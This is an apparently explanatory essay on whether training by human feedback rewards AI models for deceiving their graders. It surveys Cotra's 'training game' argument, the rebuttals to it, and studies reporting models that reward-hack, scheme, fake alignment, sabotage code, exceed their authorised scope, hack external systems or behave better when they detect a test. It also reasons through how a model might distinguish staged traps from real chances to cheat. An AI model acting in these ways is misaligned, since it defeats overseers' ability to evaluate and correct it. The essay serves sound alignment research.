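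Training resembles this hiring process because it selects a network by its behaviour and reveals little about what produces that behaviour. Cotra's example uses invented objects called thneebs. Every thneeb in the training data is red and has the same shape. When the choice is then between a red object of a different shape and a thneeb-shaped object of a different colour, people go by shape, but researchers have found that networks usually go by colour. Both rules fit every training example, so the network has made no mistake by the standard of its training. The diamond vault example, which Cotra helped to devise that same year, poses the same problem with its two reporters.

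A sycophant model pursues approval single-mindedly. Cotra imagines a financial adviser that puts its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent.

Her example of a schemer is a model that designs drugs. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so training happens to produce a drive to understand physics and chemistry. Later the model works out that it is in training, and that its developers would remove this drive if they noticed it. From then on it designs drugs exactly as a saint would, until people can no longer control it.

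Sycophants and schemers both play to the grader, but a sycophant wants the approval itself, while a schemer needs it to pursue another goal. Developers who catch a deception can penalize it, but Cotra doubted that they could tell whether this had produced a saint or a model that hides its deception better.

In 2021 she presented this as an open disagreement. Optimists thought that rewarding honest answers where people can check them would probably make models honest where people can't check. Pessimists expected schemers to be the easiest models for training to find.

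### An argument with three assumptions

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), took a side, but only under stated conditions. She imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research at a computer, and she assumed that:

- **Magma races forward.** It tries to build the most powerful model it can and doesn't stop before the model could defeat humanity.
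- **The method scales far.** Cotra calls the method "human feedback on diverse tasks". Larger models and harder tasks are enough to make Alex capable of advancing science by itself.
- **The safety effort is naive.** Magma works hard to make Alex behave well from day to day, but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

She found the second assumption plausible. She adopted the other two without believing them, to work out what would happen if nobody took special care. People who cite her conclusion without these conditions make it sound more like a forecast than it is.

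Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. After that, it is trained with reinforcement learning on tasks such as solving mathematical puzzles, writing software and giving business advice. Much of the reward comes from people's judgements, and the rest from automatic measures such as a game score. Cotra focused on human feedback because, in her experience, many researchers were optimistic about it but already considered purely automatic rewards dangerous.

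### What the model would understand

The argument depends on *situational awareness*, a model's understanding of itself and its circumstances. According to Ngo and colleagues, this understanding is what lets a model deliberately exploit a flawed reward, which they call "situationally-aware reward hacking".

Cotra describes a spectrum of situational awareness. A video game character has none. GPT-3 could say that it was a language model from OpenAI, but its knowledge seemed superficial because it could not reliably predict text describing its own design and training. A dog may grasp that it is less likely to get into trouble for stealing food when nobody is looking. Schoolchildren understand a fair amount about how their teachers grade. Cotra expects Alex to understand more than any of these, and compares it to an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect grades.

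She doesn't think this would take brilliant insight. The ratings carry information about what people notice and what they get wrong. Magma would tell Alex that it is a machine learning model, because an assistant that knows this is more useful. It would also want Alex to do machine learning research, which requires understanding how training works. Hiding all these clues would remove much of Alex's commercial value.

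Such a model would then find situations where honesty earns less reward. Some arise because the graders are wrong. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when Alex would get more reward by keeping quiet if it worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun. She thinks it would be very surprising if the people choosing feedback today had no such errors.

In other situations, Alex could win approval with something milder than a lie. It could make itself seem harder-working or kinder than it is, much as a barista earns bigger tips by being charming. It could also exploit people's tendency to undervalue some things. For example, a model that runs a supply chain might improve the chain's everyday efficiency but neglect its resilience to rare shortages, which managers wouldn't notice until a shortage came.

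Cotra calls the resulting strategy *playing the training game*. Alex makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to Magma's researchers, while "intentionally and knowingly disregarding their intent" whenever it conflicts with reward.

### Why honesty can at best tie

Cotra gives no formula, but the core of her argument fits in one line. Let $r_h(x)$ be the reward for acting honestly in situation $x$, and let $r_d(x)$ be the most that any dishonest action would earn there. A model that is always honest earns $r_h$ every time. A model that plays the training game is honest where that pays and dishonest where that pays better, so its average advantage is

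$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_h, r_d)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r_h\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; r_d - r_h)\big] \ge 0.$$

The advantage is never negative, and it is zero only if dishonesty never earns a higher reward than honesty in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2% of situations a comforting falsehood earns 0.9 and the truth earns 0.4, and that honesty is best in all the others. The game player's advantage is then $0.02 \times 0.5$, or 0.01, which is small but still pushes training toward playing the game.

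Even if developers removed every such situation, the two strategies would only earn equal reward, so the reward would not favor honesty. Cotra suspected that playing the training game would still be more likely, but did not defend that claim in the essay.

The formula assumes a game player that never misjudges an opportunity. Suppose the model also lies in another 2% of situations where the grader notices, and loses 0.6 each time. It then loses 0.012 on average, which is more than it gained, so the honest model scores higher. The inequality therefore applies to a model that is very good at predicting its graders, as Alex is under Cotra's second assumption. A weaker model may well score higher by simply being honest.

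### Better graders and a different game

The obvious response is to hire better graders. The essay's *Appendices* consider a version in which Alex talks to flat-earthers while people who know the Earth is round grade its honesty. Magma could repeat this at increasing levels of knowledge, with twelve-year-olds grading Alex's answers to nine-year-olds, fifteen-year-olds grading its answers to twelve-year-olds, and so on. After enough of these lessons, Alex might learn that somebody better informed is always watching and that honesty is the safe policy.

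Cotra replies that Magma can't keep supplying better-informed graders, and that Alex would know this. Alex could always act as if its graders were the most thoughtful people Magma might plausibly employ, and tell the truth except where even they could be misled. In her medieval example, saying that the Earth moves would be no safer even if the Church brought in the most brilliant scholars of the age.

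She treats the other standard remedies in the same way:

| Remedy | What Cotra expects it to achieve | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to answer as a very wise person would | Answers that look better | Answers that match what ordinary people think a wise person would say |
| Requiring proofs or reasons | Good results in mathematics and physics | Persuasive but wrong arguments in fields such as policy and economics |
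| Feedback from many kinds of people | More uncertainty about who is grading, and so less manipulation | Flattery, which works on most people, and clues about the grader |
| Staged temptations, with a penalty for giving in | Fewer attempts at fraud or hacking | Opportunities that people could not have staged |
| Penalties for misbehaviour that comes to light later | Less of the misbehaviour that people can find | Misbehaviour that people are unlikely to find |

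Suppose some opportunities to cheat are staged, and an illicit action earns 1 extra point if the opportunity is real but loses 9 if it is a trap. The action raises the model's expected score only if the chance of a trap is below 10%. A model that can't tell the two apart, and believes half of all opportunities are traps, would expect to lose 4 points by acting, so it should abstain every time, even when the opportunity is real. Cotra accepts this, but she worries about a model that discovers something no human knows, such as a security flaw that nobody at Magma could have recognised. That model could be nearly certain that nobody had set a trap.

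She expects these remedies to eliminate most ordinary safety problems, such as prejudiced speech or the careless deletion of a company's code. But she thinks they only change which behaviour earns reward, and the model would still do whatever earns the most. To prevent that, developers would need to stop taking good behaviour at face value. They could learn to read a model's internal workings, which is the aim of eliciting latent knowledge, or train graders to reward honest procedures instead of good results.

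The breadth of this argument is also a weakness, because good behaviour alone can't settle whether it is right. If a model passes every safety test, a believer can say that it has learned to recognise the tests. Cotra saw this difficulty and predicted that optimists and pessimists would keep drawing opposite conclusions from the same observations.

### The further step to takeover

Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold, but this requires more than the training game. In her scenario, Magma deploys huge numbers of copies of Alex, research accelerates, and people lose track of what the copies are doing. The reward then depends on crude signs such as rising profits. At some point, copies would get more reward by seizing control of it than by earning it, and copies with other goals would also do better without human control. Someone can accept the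 training game and reject this step, which requires models that are powerful enough to take over and would try to. Cotra notes that students, employees and politicians play to their graders all the time without causing a catastrophe.

### Would training find the strategy?

When Cotra says that training "incentivises" the game, she means that playing it earns more reward than the alternatives. Most objections concern the separate question of whether training would produce a model that plays it.

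One objection is that honesty is simpler. A model that reports what it has computed needs only one account of the world, while a deceptive model needs two, and people find elaborate lies exhausting. Cotra grants that simplicity might lead training to produce an honest model if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception. She expects deception to earn too much more for that, because people have big blind spots. She adds that people do keep up difficult lies when enough depends on it, as undercover agents do.

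The outcome therefore depends mainly on the size of the gap, which evidence from language models suggests varies a great deal. In the preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, agreeing with the user brought only a slight advantage. But Wen and colleagues' hurried evaluators accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers on the reading task. Simplicity could plausibly outweigh a gap as small as the first, but probably not one as large as the second.

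Another objection is that models might learn good habits early. Adults catch children who steal, and most of those children grow up not to steal even when they could get away with it. A weak model that tries a clever trick will be caught and penalised, and might keep avoiding tricks as it improves. Cotra replies that many other habits, such as curiosity, would also have helped early on, so nothing guarantees that this one takes hold or survives once deception earns more reward. She also questions the comparison with a child, because a model begins reinforcement learning after reading an enormous amount of text, possibly including papers about reinforcement learning, and so might start playing to the grader almost at once.

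Some researchers place more trust in *gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, because it has repeatedly worked better than theory suggested it should. Cotra answers that it has been surprisingly good at finding networks that score highly, and that this is what worries her.

She also described an experiment that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognising red, and then reward it for using that ability, for instance by approaching red objects. They would have to predict correctly that it would do something else, such as approach purple ones, and repeat this success in many different areas. Few people expect anyone to manage this, but the standard is demanding, because her critics would have to predict exactly how training will fall short. A critic could reasonably answer that she is also predicting one particular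 strategy out of many, and that her prediction needs evidence too.

In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton estimates a less than 1% chance that transformative AI will, by default, cooperate during training so that it can escape oversight and pursue other goals later. His estimate is about these schemers, and he explicitly excludes models that pursue reward directly and exploit flaws in it. Even if he is right, Cotra's sycophants remain possible, and they are enough for the stronger prediction.

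### Turner: what reward does to a network

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, disputed a premise he thought many of these arguments shared. In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), he argued that people had confused what reward does with what a trained system wants. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but doesn't automatically make the system want reward.

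Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no particular reason to want it pressed. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care less about rubbish. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but they came to care about friendship, food and status instead.

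Turner defined a *reward optimiser* as a system that would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. He thought reinforcement learning was unlikely to produce one.

Readers of the essay replied that a system that understands the world well will usually score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to do the task. If so, gradient descent should gradually favour pursuing reward. Training would settle on trying to do the task only if the reward matched the task almost perfectly, and human approval does not. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, records a further dispute over which algorithms Turner's argument covers. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that reward is the target for a broad range of them, and the questioner asked for proofs or experiments that would show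 where the boundary lies.

Turner has since given up part of his argument. He had reasoned that a system can't learn to seek reward early in training because it doesn't yet have the concept. That may be true of a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. This is close to Cotra's reply about the child. Turner also now takes seriously what he calls *self-fulfilling misalignment*, in which a model reads that clever AI systems chase reward and then behaves the way it expects such a system to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies how descriptions of AI in the training data influence a model's later behavior. If the effect is strong, some models might play the training game partly because they were trained on so much writing about models that would.

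He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser. He points out that well-known cases of reward hacking, such as a program that contains the expected test results instead of computing them, show a system completing a task in an unintended way, not valuing the reward itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly blatant gaming, then gave them the chance to rewrite their own reward, which they did in well under 1% of trials.

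This is a good objection to the view that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition, but it weakens the stronger prediction less. A model can play to its grader without valuing reward for its own sake, just as a student can write what the examiner likes in order to become a doctor. Cotra allowed for this, and wrote that Alex might well end up with strange motives that had little to do with reward. Her argument requires a model that understands the grading and uses that understanding against the graders' intent.

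### Belrose and Pope: tools that work on the inside

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have far more power over AI systems than anyone has over other people, because they can read and change every weight in a network. Parents and employers can observe only behaviour, yet most people turn out reasonably well. Belrose and Pope expect gradient descent to remove any ability to plot secretly, because a network could use that capacity to do its task better. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, reports in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

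Their argument is strongest against a schemer whose private plans contribute nothing to its score, because such plans take up capacity and training might well remove them. It is weaker against the training game, because a network that models its grader's blind spots scores higher wherever those blind spots matter. Gradient descent can change every weight, but it does so to increase reward, which is based on approval, so it will strengthen the parts of the network that model the blind spots.

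*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also points out that researchers can have all of a model's weights without understanding them. In a small example of this, Wen and colleagues' probe failed despite complete access to the model. Access would be a much better safeguard if researchers could read what a network represents about its graders.

### Steinhardt's forecast

In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, defined deception as fooling or manipulating the supervisor instead of doing the task. He proposed that if an ability would help a model do better in training, it will probably emerge eventually, even if today's models show little of it. He also expected larger models with more data to replace simple rules with more complicated ones. Giving a true answer is a simple rule that earns approval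 most of the time, but the harder rule of giving the answer a particular person will accept earns more from a fallible judge once a model is good enough at predicting people.

Steinhardt's reasoning implies that a long record of honest behaviour in weaker models gives little reason to expect honesty from stronger ones if the weaker models could not have gained by deceiving.

Cotra similarly thought in 2022 that she could learn little from experiments on existing models, because they lacked the creativity and situational awareness to knowingly play to the grader. She compared such experiments to aliens studying mice to learn whether approaching humans would be dangerous. That reason for setting experiments aside is now much weaker.

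### Models that notice the test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason explicitly, before acting, about rules against *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In OpenAI's o3, this reduced covert actions from 13% of cases to 0.4%.

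The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found evidence that this belief affected the models' behaviour, with covert actions less common when the models were aware of the evaluation than when they weren't. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the models improved partly because they recognised the test.

This is among the most relevant evidence for the stronger prediction, because it concerns what a model believes about its situation and what happens when that belief changes. Some covert actions broke explicit rules, so the models had the information they needed to recognise that those actions went against what was intended. But the scoring was largely automatic, and the models had no human grader to win over. A model that behaves better during a test may also not be trying to please whoever is running it. Its training may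 have linked signs of a safety test with careful behaviour, much as liking red became linked with a high rating in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

### Cheating when a program keeps the score

METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in tests it ran in June 2026. METR does not consider the resulting figures robust. Programs score most of METR's tasks, so a model can raise its score by passing an automated check without persuading a person.

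Cheating doesn't by itself show that a model knew what people wanted. METR had examined this question with earlier models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When researchers asked the models about the strategies they had used, the models disavowed them and recognised that they went against the user's intentions. This rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that the models had misunderstood the task. But a model can recognise a violation when asked about it without having considered the user's intentions while working.

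In August 2026, METR reported a more direct interest in the grader. The month before, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. From the agents' behaviour and reasoning, METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers appeared to be a lesser motive.

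These agents evidently knew that something was scoring them, and they went to great lengths to learn about it. The hovering robot hand had no information about its scorer. The agents' interest in the scorer doesn't show how they understood their instructions. They may have known that nobody would want the break-in, or they may have treated everything within reach as part of the exercise.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model that exceeds its permissions is not doing what its developers intended, but it might exceed them to finish a task faster. The reported reason also leaves unclear who or what was grading the model and whether it understood that it had crossed a line.

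In all the cases where the grader is known, programs did most of the grading, which limits what these cases can show about human approval. The cases do support the general mechanism, in which a capable model picks up on how it is measured and pursues the measurement. But the optimists Cotra hoped to persuade had already accepted that automatic rewards were risky. They could say that a person who read the transcripts would have rejected the cheating, so human feedback would have corrected it.

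### What human feedback did to a model that had learned to cheat

An Anthropic experiment bears on that reply. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real programming environments, where automatic checks supplied the reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

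The model also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage work on the researchers' code. The researchers had given the model knowledge of how to cheat and chosen environments where cheating would earn reward, so the experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to such behavior but not how often it does.

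One of their remedies suggests that the model represented cheating as a violation. When the training instructions presented the same cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The actions and rewards were much the same in both cases, so the model was evidently responding to whether the cheating went against what people wanted. This is some of the best evidence that a model can register a departure from intent during training, though that falls short of planning around it.

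The researchers then applied RLHF safety training to the misaligned model, using ordinary chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Cotra had predicted much the same pattern, in which feedback removes only the bad behaviour that graders see. There is also a less sinister explanation. Networks often fail to carry a lesson from one kind of situation to another, so the model may not have worked out where people were looking. The researchers found that using more varied situations in the safety training was an effective remedy. Cotra had expected variety to help only by making the model less sure of who was grading it.
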